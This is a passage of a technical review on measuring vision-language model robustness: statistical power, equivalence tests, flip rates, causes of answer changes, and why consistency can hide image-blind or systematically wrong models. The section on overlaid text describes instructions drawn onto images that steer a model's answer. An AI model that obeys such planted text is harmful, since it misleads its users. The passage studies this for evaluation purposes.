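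*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) found that many published comparisons of language models had too little statistical power to reliably detect the differences they reported. On SST-2, a sentiment test with 1,821 items, a new model needed to be about 1.0 point better for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points. Card et al. also warn that significant results from underpowered tests exaggerate the true difference. In case B, a difference must exceed about 2.8 points to be significant, so a true one-point loss that reached significance would appear almost three times too large.

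In their image tests, Saxena and colleagues call an accuracy loss of at most one point benign. With their sample of 869 MMBench questions and the average flip rates for mild changes, the 95 per cent interval for a single setting extends about 1.1 points on either side of the estimate. So even when a setting shows no loss, the true loss could be slightly above one point.

Statistical power depends on the questions a model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other, so questions that never flip use compute without adding information. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 5,604 questions were either right every time or wrong every time. Leaving those out would have kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that 4-bit compression caused. It would be a mistake to leave them out when measuring flip rates,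 because that would remove many of the stable answers and inflate the rate.

### Showing that accuracy has changed little

A tester needs an equivalence test to support a claim of "little change". The tester chooses a margin m, the largest accuracy difference that would not matter in practice. The test succeeds if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the accuracy difference lies entirely between −m and +m. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one to rule out a loss larger than m and one to rule out a gain larger than m. The tester has to set m before seeing the interval, because otherwise they could choose a margin just wide enough to contain it.

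With a margin of 2 points, case A passes because its 90 per cent interval runs from −1.5 to −0.5. Its loss is statistically significant but too small to matter by that standard. Case B fails because its interval runs from −3.4 to +1.4. It gives good evidence neither of a loss nor that any loss is small.

Like case B, most of the comparisons Singh collected showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence. With a 2-point margin, this was true of 69 per cent of those with older compressed models and 78 per cent of those with newer ones. Only 11 of the 1,707 comparisons showed both, as case A does. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and found no margin stated in advance for any of them.

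Singh gives a formula for the number of questions an equivalence test needs if the true difference is zero:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × f / m².

For the median flip rate of 12 per cent and a 2-point margin, the result is 1,855 questions, which is too few for the 80 per cent power Singh intends. The value 0.84 gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80 per cent chance of success, but both must succeed, and the chance of that is only 60 per cent. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives the intended power and raises the requirement to about 2,570 questions, or more if the true difference isn't zero.

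An equivalence test on accuracy doesn't measure whether individual answers are stable. When Wani and colleagues shrank 3,493 images, Qwen3-VL-2B had 95 harmful flips (right to wrong) and 106 helpful ones (wrong to right). McNemar's exact p is about 0.48, and the 90 per cent interval for the accuracy difference runs from −0.35 to +0.98 points, which would pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin. Yet shrinking the images changed almost 8 per cent of the model's answers. With enough questions, a model that flips on a quarter of them can still pass.

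To claim that a model's answers are stable, the tester needs to limit the flip rate itself. The tester can set a maximum in advance, say 3 per cent, and check whether the upper end of the flip rate's confidence interval stays below it. In case A, 10 flips in 1,000 questions give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, so the model passes. In case B, the interval is about 22 to 28 per cent, so the model fails.

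A model can become less sure of its answers while accuracy and flips both stay steady. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, illustrate this with an image classifier that accepts a label only if the label's probability is at least 0.8. If the probability of the right label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the prediction is still correct, but the system now rejects it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) found a similar effect in a VLM tested on 149 POPE questions whose correct answer was yes. Masking part of the image could considerably weaken the model's preference for "yes" over "no" without changing its answer.

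## Why do answers change when the content of the image has not?

An image passes through several stages before a VLM answers, and an irrelevant change can have an effect at each one. The software first resizes the image to a fixed size, though some models keep the original size up to a limit. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and can erase small details. The model then cuts the result into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide. If the image shifts by two pixels, a seventh of the pixels in each 14-pixel patch come from the patch next to it, and a thin letter that lay inside one patch may now straddle two.

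A vision encoder turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers that also reflects the patch's position. Each list depends on the other patches too, so a change in one patch can affect all the lists. A connecting layer converts the lists into visual tokens, which the language model processes together with the question. The language model then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Without random sampling, it adds the most probable token to the text and repeats the step. When the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny difference in the input can change which one is chosen, and so change the answer.

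### A larger picture or a larger canvas

Schild and de Melo made images larger in two ways to separate the effects of the early stages. Enlarging a picture by interpolation spreads the same content over more patches. Placing it on a larger white canvas leaves its pixels unchanged but adds blank patches and can move the patch boundaries. It also makes the picture smaller if the model has to shrink the whole canvas. The canvas grew in one dimension or both, with the picture in the centre or top-left corner. The table shows, for five of the ten models, the percentage of initially right answers that stayed right, averaged over a range of sizes (the AUSC).

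| Model | Picture enlarged | Both dimensions, centre | Both dimensions, corner | One dimension, centre | One dimension, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 89.0 | 70.7 | 69.4 | 52.1 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 77.7 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.1 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.1 | 67.3 | 59.3 | 72.3 | 58.9 |

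Schild and de Melo describe three main causes of failure: lost detail, effects of how the picture is divided into patches, and diluted attention. Detail can be lost when the picture fills less of the frame. For example, a model that shrinks every image to 336 by 336 pixels and uses 14-pixel patches has 576 patches for a picture that fills the frame. If the canvas is twice as wide and twice as high as the picture, only 144 of those patches contain the picture, so small print may become unreadable.

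Schild and de Melo conclude that the problem with padding an image is the elongated shape it can produce. A very wide canvas gives patches combinations of row and column positions that were rare in training, so the model's position codes may work poorly. Another possible explanation is diluted attention, in which the language model spreads its processing over many blank tokens and gives less weight to the relevant ones. If this were the main problem, padding both dimensions should do more damage than padding one, because tripling both gives nine times as many patches, while tripling only the width gives three times as many. But padding one dimension lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 per cent, while padding both lowered it by at most 10 per cent.

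The comparison is good evidence that blank tokens alone don't explain the losses. It is weaker evidence that the position codes explain them, because the researchers didn't change those codes while keeping everything else fixed. An elongated canvas can also change how the software resizes the image or divides it into tiles. The effect also varies between models. With centred pictures, padding one dimension lowered Pixtral's score by 19 points more than padding both, but in the five Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models the gap was only 0.2 to 2.4 points. In LLaVA-1.5, padding both dimensions lowered the score more. That could happen if the software cropped an elongated canvas to its central square, which would keep most of a centred picture but cut off one in the corner.

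The evidence on patch boundaries is also inconclusive. In models that don't resize the image, placing the picture in the top-left corner keeps the original boundaries, so this position should do less damage if moving them is harmful. Yet with padding in both dimensions, all ten models kept fewer right answers with the picture in the corner than in the centre. Schild and de Melo attribute this to a learned preference for centred content. Any harm from moving the boundaries was evidently smaller than the harm from the corner position, but the experiment doesn't measure it separately.

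To check whether white space itself confuses models, they painted everything irrelevant to the question white in high-resolution images. All the models tested did better, so any harm from large white areas must be smaller than the benefit of removing distracting content. As evidence for diluted attention, they show maps from Qwen2-VL-2B in which attention spreads over the blank areas, taken from cases where a right answer became wrong. Maps from cases where the answer stayed right would show whether this spreading is specific to failures.

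Schild and de Melo also try to infer the cause of individual failures from the sequence of right and wrong answers as the image grows. If a model answers correctly up to some size and incorrectly beyond it, that suggests lost detail if it happens only when the picture is enlarged, and diluted attention if it also happens with padding. Answers that alternate between right and wrong suggest patch effects. But a model with low confidence could produce any of these sequences, and the researchers acknowledge that the causes can overlap. Their results show that different models fail under different treatments. Pixtral tolerates enlargement and fails on elongated canvases, while Qwen3-VL-8B does the reverse. The results don't yet show which component causes a given failure.

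### Text that covers the picture

Wani and colleagues drew the same box empty, with random characters, and with an instruction. This let them separate, without looking inside the model, the effect of covering the picture from the effect of reading the text. The table compares the flip rates for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEEDBench with those for two Gemma models.

| Model | Empty box | Random characters | Instruction | Added by the instruction's meaning |
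|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.3% | 6.4% | 19.2% | 12.8 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% | 12.4% | 20.3% | 7.9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.8% | 19.8% | 31.6% | 11.8 points |

The order is the same in all three models, but the proportions differ. The meaning of the text accounts for two thirds of the flips in the instruction condition for Qwen3-VL-2B, but less than two fifths for the Gemma models. In the Gemma models, covering the picture with an empty box causes over two fifths as many flips as the instruction does.

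The design increases the measured effect of the instruction. Each image has up to three overlays, one for each option the model had not chosen, so following the instruction always flips the answer. If a fourth overlay named the model's original choice and caused no flips, Qwen's flip rate would fall from 19.2 to 14.4 per cent, and the contribution of the overlay's meaning would fall from about 13 points to 8.

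Overlaid text evidently influenced Qwen far more when it named the right option. When Qwen's original answer was right, an overlay naming a wrong option changed it in only 10.7 per cent of cases. When the original answer was wrong, 22 per cent of overlays led to the right one. Only a third of the overlays used in those cases named the right option, so if all the corrections came from that third, such overlays worked about 66 per cent of the time. This fits the finding by Dutta and colleagues that a wrong model's second choice is often the right answer, since a small push is then enough to change the outcome.

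### Movement inside the model

A stable answer doesn't mean that the model processed both images in the same way. Wani and colleagues measured this with the language model's internal state, a long list of numbers, taken from its final layer. If u is the state for the base image and v the state for the variant, their main measure of drift is the cosine distance

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine distance between the two lists is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. This distance is hard to interpret by itself, so Wani and colleagues compared it with the distance between randomly chosen images. In Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting an image by up to 16 pixels produced a distance that was on average 4 per cent of the distance between unrelated images, and rotating it by 30 degrees produced 9 per cent. The figure for an overlaid instruction was 78 per cent, although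 the model's answer stayed the same in about four fifths of those pairs.

The average for overlays appears to include the pairs whose answer flipped, but even if those pairs had drifted as far as unrelated images do, the rest would still average about 72 per cent. A larger problem is that the researchers averaged the internal state over the words of a freely written answer but determined flips from the probabilities of the listed options. The instruction may have changed how the model worded its free answer, for instance from a phrase to a single letter, without changing which option it ranked first. If so, part of the drift would come from the wording.

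Wani and colleagues therefore base their main conclusions on states less affected by such wording, including those taken before the model writes anything. In these pre-writing states, under an open-ended prompt, overlaid instructions still moved the state about twelve times as far as shifts did, with average distances of 0.134 and 0.011. However, they don't report the distance between unrelated images at this position.

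Qwen's drift nearly matched the distance between unrelated images, but this also didn't recur in other models. Measured in the free answer, as for Qwen, the drift from overlaid instructions was only 18 per cent of that distance in Gemma-3-4B and 21 per cent in Gemma-3-12B. Yet Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-VL-2B flipped on almost the same share of overlays, so the amount of drift is a poor guide to how often different models flip.

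A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the answer is a single word. The language model scores each word by multiplying its final state h by a list of weights, so the gap between the scores of two answers is w · h, where w is the difference between their weights. If an irrelevant change moves the state by δ, the gap changes by

w · δ = |w| |δ| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the movement and w. Suppose the gap is 2 and w has length 1. A movement of length 10 at right angles to w leaves the gap at 2, while a movement of length 3 directly against w reduces it to −1 and flips the answer. What matters is how far the state moves in the one direction that separates the two answers.

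Jung and colleagues report a result that fits this account. They compared internal states just before the model begins its response. Changes that flipped the answer moved the state about as far as changes that didn't (an average of 15.2 units against 15.6), but in different directions. Directions estimated from flipping changes also worked better for correcting flips than directions estimated from harmless ones. However, a state's position along these directions barely helped to identify the tokens associated with flips, with a score of 0.55 where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect identification gives 1. The directions summarise a tendency across many images and don't explain individual flips.

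By contrast, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that flipping changes moved the internal state further than non-flipping ones at every layer. Their changes ranged from small shifts to 30-degree rotations and overlaid text. If the flipping changes were often the stronger ones, their strength alone would move the state further. Jung and colleagues reduced this problem by using mild changes and working within one type at a time. The two studies also measured different models at different points. Comparing flipping and non-flipping changes of the same type and strength at every layer would show whether distance matters by itself.

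Wani and colleagues also looked for disruption among the patches by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring patches, a quantity called Dirichlet energy. Shifting the image raised this energy by 10 units on average, and by 15 when the answer flipped. But the standard deviations were almost 70, and under rotation the energy changed slightly less in the flipped cases than on average. These results weakly support the idea that disrupted local structure causes flips.

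A change can also weaken the evidence in the picture, so that the model falls back on its default answer. On POPE, Qwen3-VL models answered "no" to nearly every question when the image was blank. When a model had wrongly reported an object in the original image, altering the image often moved it towards "no". When the answer flipped, "no" ended up about 2.6 times as probable as "yes" on average. Such a flip counts as helpful, but the model may have got the right answer only because it detected less in the picture.

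### Long answers diverge at uncertain tokens

If a model writes out its reasoning, an irrelevant visual change can also affect the answer by changing the wording of that reasoning. In one example from Jung and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B was given two nearly identical robot scenes that differed in exposure. It wrote the same text for both until one response said "a new task" and the other "another task". Either wording was reasonable, but the model continued each response from the text it had already written, and the two responses ended with different predictions about the robot's next action.

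To see where such responses diverge, Jung and colleagues ran the model separately on the base image and the variant, with the same preceding text, and compared the next token predicted in each run. When the predictions differed, they counted the token as diverging, gave both runs the same token and continued. For each token, they also calculated the margin on the variant, which is the probability of the model's first choice minus that of its second. Across 15 combinations of a model, a question set and a visual change, 93.0 per cent of the 2,775 diverging tokens had a margin below 0.3, compared with 11.7 per cent of the 88,071 others.

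Few tokens therefore diverged without a low margin, but most tokens with a low margin did not diverge. The percentages imply that about 12,900 tokens had a margin below 0.3, and only a fifth of these diverged, compared with about 1 in 400 tokens with higher margins. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a visual change that alters no probability by more than 0.05 can replace the first choice only where the margin is below 0.1. The result suggests that probabilities usually changed only modestly at each step, and that the large difference in the final answer built up as the texts separated.

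The analysis provides limited evidence about causes, for two reasons. It covers only cases where the final answer flipped, but responses that reached the same answer may contain just as many divergences, most of them harmless differences in wording. It also measures margins only on the variant. If a model gave a word 90 per cent probability on the base image but gave another word a slightly higher probability on the variant, the analysis would count this as a low-margin divergence, even though the first word's probability had fallen a great deal.

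The margin in the original response also barely predicted flips, whose probability stayed between 0.48 and 0.60 at every margin. A response can look confident overall and still contain one uncertain token where a different line of reasoning begins. Even rounding can matter at such points. Jung and colleagues note that recalculating their correction directions on a GPU could change results by several points, although the new directions matched the old ones to within a millionth.

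### Are flips near ties?

Jung and colleagues measure the margin of each token within a long response, while Rosenfeld and colleagues measure the probability of the final answer. This difference can explain why Rosenfeld and colleagues appear to contradict Jung and colleagues with their butterfly example, in which the probability of "yes" swung widely instead of staying near one half. Two responses can separate at a near tie between "a" and "another", then reach opposite answers with near certainty, which would make the final answer's probability swing widely.

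This doesn't resolve everything, because the butterfly question has a one-word answer. The first token is the whole answer, so the token margin is also the answer margin, and earlier words can't have caused a wide swing. The example shows that a small shift can substantially change an answer's probability in a single step. It is only one example. In the other study, 7 per cent of the diverging tokens also had margins of 0.3 or more.

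Rosenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that uncertainty matters for short answers too. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, confidence and visual stability had a correlation of 0.76 across questions, so the answers that flipped tended to have lower confidence. But a lower-confidence answer isn't necessarily close to flipping. If the probability of "yes" is 0.7, it must fall by more than 0.2 before "no" becomes more probable.

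For one-word answers, researchers could settle the question by recording the log-probability gap

d = log P(yes) − log P(no)

for every base image and variant. In a flip, d changes sign, so the total movement equals the distance from zero on the base image plus the distance on the variant. If the probability of "yes" goes from 0.52 to 0.48, with "no" taking up the rest, the total is 0.16, which is a near tie. If it goes from 0.9 to 0.1, the total is 4.4. The distribution of these totals over all flips would show how common each kind is. Comparing them with the movements in pairs that didn't flip would show whether flips need unusually large movements or just a small initial gap.

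For long answers, researchers need an experiment that separates the effect of the image from the effect of the words already written. They could cut both responses at the first token where they differ, then have the model continue from each of the two tokens with each image, which gives four responses per pair. If the final answer usually follows the token regardless of the image, the near tie between the tokens was enough to cause the flip. If it follows the image instead, the altered image keeps pushing the model towards a different answer, and the first differing token is only an early sign of that.

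## Does a high consistency score mean that a model is reliable?

A high consistency score means that a model's answers rarely change when irrelevant features of the image change. Stable answers are right more often than unstable ones, so a high score is some evidence of correctness. But a model can also be consistent because it ignores the image, or because it misreads every version in the same way.

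### Stable answers are right more often

Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on the NaturalBench questions for which its answer never changed. Besides making visual variants, they reworded each question in ten ways and translated it into 11 languages.

| Answer stable under | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 67% | 85% |
| Translation | 61% | 87% |
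| Visual changes | 71% | 88% |
| Visual changes and rewording | 55% | 89% |
| All three | 43% | 91% |
| All questions, stable or not | 100% | 79% |

The table implies that accuracy on the visually unstable questions was only about 56 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but an unchanged answer is weaker reassurance. Only 12 per cent of the visually stable answers were wrong, yet stable answers were so common that they accounted for about 40 per cent of the model's errors. These estimates are slightly uncertain because Rosenfeld and colleagues report an any-flip rate of 36 per cent elsewhere, which implies that 64 per cent of questions were stable, not 71. In that case, accuracy on the unstable questions would be 62 per cent, and the stable answers would account for 36 per cent of the errors.

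In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found a similar pattern with charts. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B 900 questions about charts drawn by a program, and redrew each chart in eight other styles without changing the data. On 623 questions, the model's answers agreed across at least three quarters of the styles. The model answered 84 per cent of these questions correctly on the original charts, compared with 36 per cent of the other 277. Those 623 questions still included 97 of its 273 errors.

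Both studies compare questions answered by the same model, so they don't show that the more consistent of two models is also more accurate. On SEEDBench, the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model had accuracy not far above guessing, but it changed its answers less often than the larger version.

Stability probably predicts correctness because both depend on how easy a question is for the model. Visual stability is closely correlated with the model's confidence, so the probability of the first answer may already contain much of the information in 27 extra runs. Comparing the accuracy of stable and unstable answers given with equal confidence would show how much the extra runs add.

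Some closed models don't reveal their confidence. For these, Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which kinds of change flipped the answers of small open models, and trained a simple classifier to predict from this whether Gemini 2.0 Flash, a larger closed model, would be right. They used three quarters of the questions for training and the rest for testing. The classifier picked out 40 per cent of Gemini's right answers, and 92 per cent of the answers it picked were right. At the same level of precision, selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence found only 21 per cent of the right ones.

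Gemini was right on 82 per cent of all questions, so the classifier's 92 per cent precision is only 10 percentage points better than accepting every answer. The test may also have been small. If Rosenfeld and colleagues used the same 560 images as in their other tests of Gemini, the last quarter contained 140 questions, and the classifier picked 50 answers, of which 46 were right. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its precision would then run from 81 to 98 per cent, which includes the 82 per cent from accepting every answer. The classifier also needs gold answers for training, and it may not work for another model or set of questions, since the overlap between models' flips was limited.

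### Consistent without using the image

A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to every version of it, so its joint consistency rate is 100 per cent.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, found a model close to this extreme. They asked medical VLMs yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether an X-ray shows a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They changed the wording of the questions and left the X-rays alone, so their flip rates measure sensitivity to wording. They also asked each question with the image removed, and sorted the answers into four groups:

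- Ideal: the answer is the same for every wording and changes when the image is removed.
- Fragile: the answer depends on the wording and changes when the image is removed.
- Dangerous: the answer is the same for every wording and also without the image.
- Worst: the answer depends on the wording but is the same without the image.

LLaVA-Rad, a model built for radiology, had a flip rate of 1.5 per cent on 732 questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays. That was the lowest rate in the study, but 98.5 per cent of the model's answers fell in the dangerous group and none were ideal.

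The test does not fully justify the names of the groups. Even a model that reads every X-ray perfectly will often give the answer it would have guessed without the X-ray, and all those answers count as dangerous if they are also consistent. Their number depends on how well the model can guess, which can be calculated from the published accuracies for the four groups. When a question has only two possible answers and the model changes its answer after the image is removed, exactly one of its two answers is right, so accuracy without the image can be calculated from accuracy with it.

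| Model on PadChest | Flip rate | Dangerous | Changed by removing the image | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 1.5% | 98.5% | 0.7% | 82.6% | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | 25.4% | 44.7% | 35.1% | 61.7% | 96.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 81.7% | 9.1% | 57.1% | 42.3% | 98.0% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers tuned | 43.6% | 53.8% | 28.2% | 71.7% | 98.3% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers tuned | 23.8% | 60.7% | 21.5% | 41.5% | 61.8% |

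Three of the five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly without seeing an X-ray. Always saying yes would get only 81 per cent right, so most of the other answers must be guessable from the wording. A model that read X-rays perfectly, but guessed as MedGemma does without them, would change only 2 per cent of its answers when the image was removed, so nearly all of its consistent answers would count as dangerous. On these questions, the dangerous share can't distinguish this model from one that ignores the image.

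The conclusion holds up better for LLaVA-Rad. Without the X-rays, its guesses were wrong on 132 of the 732 questions, so a perfect reader with the same guesses would have changed 132 answers on seeing the images. LLaVA-Rad changed five, all from wrong to right. The images did have some influence, since removing them usually shifted the probabilities of yes and no, but the shift almost never changed the answer. The model's flip rate and its accuracy of 82.6 per cent would both look respectable to a hospital that didn't run the no-image baseline.

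Sadanandan and Behzadan also replaced the X-rays with other patients' X-rays. Depending on the model and the collection, 78 to 97 per cent of the dangerous answers stayed the same, compared with 26 to 77 per cent of the ideal ones. This is a useful second check because a missing image is an unusual input, and a model may react to the lack of an image even if it doesn't use what the image shows.

Across five models and two collections of X-rays, the flip rate and the dangerous share had a correlation of −0.89. This is partly due to the definitions, since an inconsistent answer can't count as dangerous. The share of answers that change when the image is removed isn't linked to the flip rate by definition, but the two still have a correlation of about 0.83. In this small set of models, the ones that used the image less were more consistent. The ten results come from only two base models and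 their tuned versions, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

### Misreading every version in the same way

A model can also use the image, give the same answer every time, and be wrong. If it reads the bars of a chart as 10 units too high in every style, changing the colours or the typeface won't reveal the error.

Khanbayov and Kurban describe exactly which errors a given edit can reveal. They change the data behind a chart in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, then check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. For example, if they double every value, the model's answer should double too. The check compares the model's answers with each other, so it doesn't need the gold answer.

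Suppose the correct reading is 40, and two models both answer 50. One always adds 10, and the other always reads values 25 per cent too high. The table gives each model's answer after an edit and, in brackets, the answer expected from its original reading of 50.

| Edit | Correct answer | Model that adds 10 | Model that reads 25% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours | 40 | 50 (50) | 50 (50) |
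| Every value doubled | 80 | 90 (100) | 100 (100) |
| Every value raised by 20 | 60 | 70 (70) | 75 (70) |

New colours reveal neither error. Doubling the values reveals the first error but not the second, and raising them by 20 reveals the second but not the first. To state this generally, write a for the correct answer, e(a) for what the model reports, and φ(a) for what the correct answer becomes after the edit. The model's answer to the edited chart is e(φ(a)), and the answer expected from its original reading is φ(e(a)). The edit fails to reveal the error if

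e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)).

e and φ commute when applying them in either order gives the same result, so that e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)). When only the style changes, φ(a) = a, and both sides equal e(a). Every error commutes with a change that does not change the answer, so adding more styles can never reveal an error that is the same in all of them.

Two edits are enough for any error of the form e(a) = αa + β, which covers both models in the table. The appendix describes the paper's proofs as drafted with AI assistance and still in need of independent checking, but this one takes two lines:

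- multiplying by c: e(ca) − c × e(a) = β(1 − c)
- adding δ: e(a + δ) − (e(a) + δ) = δ(α − 1)

If c isn't 1, the first difference is zero only when β = 0. If δ isn't 0, the second is zero only when α = 1. A model that passes both checks exactly therefore has α = 1 and β = 0, which means it reads correctly.

In practice, the check allows for small discrepancies, which weakens the guarantee. Khanbayov and Kurban ignore differences of up to 5 per cent. If the editor had raised the values by 5 instead of 20, the second model would have answered 56.25 instead of the 55 implied by its original reading. It would have passed, because the difference is 2.3 per cent.

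Labels behave differently from numbers. Suppose a model always confuses categories A and B, answering A when B is correct and B when A is correct. If the correct answer is B and the editor swaps the two labels, the correct answer becomes A and the model's answer changes from A to B. Its answers are consistent with the swap, so the error stays hidden. Moving every label one place along (A to B, B to C, and so on) reveals the error, because the correct answer becomes C and the model answers C, whereas its first answer of A implied B.

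On 150 charts with six categories, rotating all the labels flagged 66 answers and swapping two flagged 8. This supports the advice to rotate the labels. Khanbayov and Kurban also see the eightfold difference as confirmation of their theory, but the match is probably a coincidence. In the theory, a swap misses 48 of the 720 possible ways to mix up six labels and a full rotation misses 6, so the factor of eight applies to errors missed, whereas the experiment measured errors found. If all 720 mix-ups were equally common, a single question would reveal about 53 per cent of them with a swap and 80 per cent with a rotation, a ratio of only 1.5.

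Khanbayov and Kurban also applied their edits to the 97 chart questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had consistently answered wrong, although not every edit suited every question.

| Edit | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Multiply the values | 57 of 64 |
| Add to the values | 48 of 64 |
| Delete the largest item | 4 of 24 |
| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 |
| Change the range of an axis | 13 of 97 |

The pattern largely fits the theory. Changing an axis doesn't change the correct answer, so it should reveal none of these errors. It flagged a small number, which shows that the model's errors weren't perfectly regular. No edit revealed a problem in 28 of the 97 answers. Combining the score based on these edits with agreement across styles distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than agreement alone. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the combined score ranked the right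 one higher 91 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for agreement alone.

The method requires the data behind the chart. For 218 published charts, Khanbayov and Kurban used another model to extract the data, then redrew the charts and doubled the values. GPT-4o failed the check on 47.5 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22.0 per cent. GPT-4o had answered only 38.7 per cent of the original questions wrongly, so on at least 8.8 per cent of the charts its first answer was right but its answer to the doubled version didn't match. A failed check shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one.

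### Changes that should alter the answer

*VisualFLIP* extends this kind of test to pictures that aren't charts. In each of its 687 image pairs, a small edit changes the correct answer to a fixed question. One edit turns a mirror in a diagram so that a laser beam ends somewhere else. Others change the number of tiger faces in a cluttered scene or the weight printed on an object. Programs drew 515 pairs, and an image generator made the other 172 by editing mathematical puzzles.

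The model receives the two images in separate conversations. For eight of the 24 models, the table gives accuracy per image, pair accuracy (the share of pairs with both answers right) and the collapse rate (the share of pairs with the same answer for both images, among pairs with at least one right answer).

| Model | Accuracy per image | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 81.2% | 7.3% |
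| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 57.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.0% | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.8% | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.3% | 25.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 23.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.7% | 9.2% | 53.0% |

Stronger models tend to collapse less, but accuracy doesn't determine the collapse rate. Qwen3-VL-32B got exactly one image right in about 49 per cent of pairs, and in most of those it repeated its answer. Kimi K2.6 got exactly one right in about 26 per cent of pairs, but it repeated its answer in only 2 per cent of all pairs. In the other pairs where it got one image right, it either gave two different answers or gave one response from which the scoring program couldn't extract an answer. Such responses never count as repeats, so a model that often produces them will have a misleadingly low collapse rate.

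A model that repeats its answer may have used the right part of the image but failed to detect a small edit there, rather than ignored the image. The collapse rate fell when edits to some of the program-drawn scenes changed more of the relevant objects, which suggests that missed detail explains part of the collapse. A consistency score would still reward this failure, because a model that can't detect a small difference won't change its answer when that difference is irrelevant.

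Showing both images in one conversation changed the results. Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its first answer in 6.8 per cent of pairs when the conversations were separate, but in 39.2 per cent when it saw the edited image after answering about the original in the same conversation. For GPT-5-mini the rate rose from 27.6 to 48.4 per cent, while for GPT-4o it fell from 50.6 to 13.2 per cent. The two rates have different denominators, so only large differences are informative, but these are large enough to matter for consistency tests. If a tester shows a base image and its variant in the same conversation, the model may repeat an answer because it has already given it, and the repetition may reveal little about how the model sees the second image.

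### Why both kinds of test are needed

A model can pass a consistency test by never changing its answer, because the test changes only something irrelevant and counts an unchanged answer as a success. That model would fail VisualFLIP, which changes something relevant and counts an unchanged answer as a failure. A model that always changed its answer would pass VisualFLIP but fail the consistency test.

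| | Answer changes after a relevant change | Answer stays after a relevant change |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer stays after an irrelevant change** | The model follows the relevant evidence | The model ignores the image or misses the detail |
| **Answer changes after an irrelevant change** | The model reacts to almost anything, or guesses | The model follows irrelevant features and misses the relevant one |

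A consistency score can't distinguish between the two cells in the top row, and a collapse rate can't distinguish between the two in the left column. VisualFLIP covers both by comparing how five models respond to edits that reverse the answer and to edits of the same size in an irrelevant part of the picture.

| Model | Answer changed after a relevant edit | Answer changed after an irrelevant edit | Difference |
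|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96% | 2% | 94 points |
| GLM-4.6V | 77% | 18% | 59 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 20% | 56 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 76% | 25% | 51 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 40% | 41 points |

GPT-5-mini ranks second if we count only relevant edits and last if we also count irrelevant ones. Many of its answers apparently changed in response to any edit at all. Subtracting the rate of changed answers after irrelevant edits from the rate after relevant edits gives a fairer summary, because two trivial strategies then score zero. A model that ignores the image changes 0 per cent of its answers after either kind of edit, and one that guesses among four options changes about 75 per cent.

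A model can do well on this difference and still be wrong, because the table counts whether the answer changed and not what it changed to. The model that always adds 10 to a bar's value would keep its answer when the colours changed and give a new one when the values changed. VisualFLIP's pair accuracy would expose the error because it requires both answers to be right. Doubling every value would also expose it, without any gold answers, because the model's answer would not double. Adding the same amount to every value would not, because the model's answer would rise by that amount, just as a correct answer would.

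### What happens when consistency becomes the goal

A model trained to give the same answer to equivalent inputs can learn to read the image more reliably or to depend on it less. Sadanandan and Behzadan tuned MedGemma to give similar yes and no probabilities for different wordings of a question. When they tuned all layers, the flip rate fell from 42.9 to 4.1 per cent on 98 questions from a MIMIC-CXR set with equal numbers of yes and no answers. The share of answers that changed when the image was removed also fell, from 44.9 to 19.4 per cent.

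The same training had the opposite effect on LLaVA-Rad's answers about PadChest. Its flip rate rose from 1.5 to 25.4 per cent, and its accuracy fell by 21 points. Removing the image changed 35.1 per cent of its answers, up from 0.7 per cent before the training. Using the image more did not help the model, because every consistent answer that the image changed was wrong.

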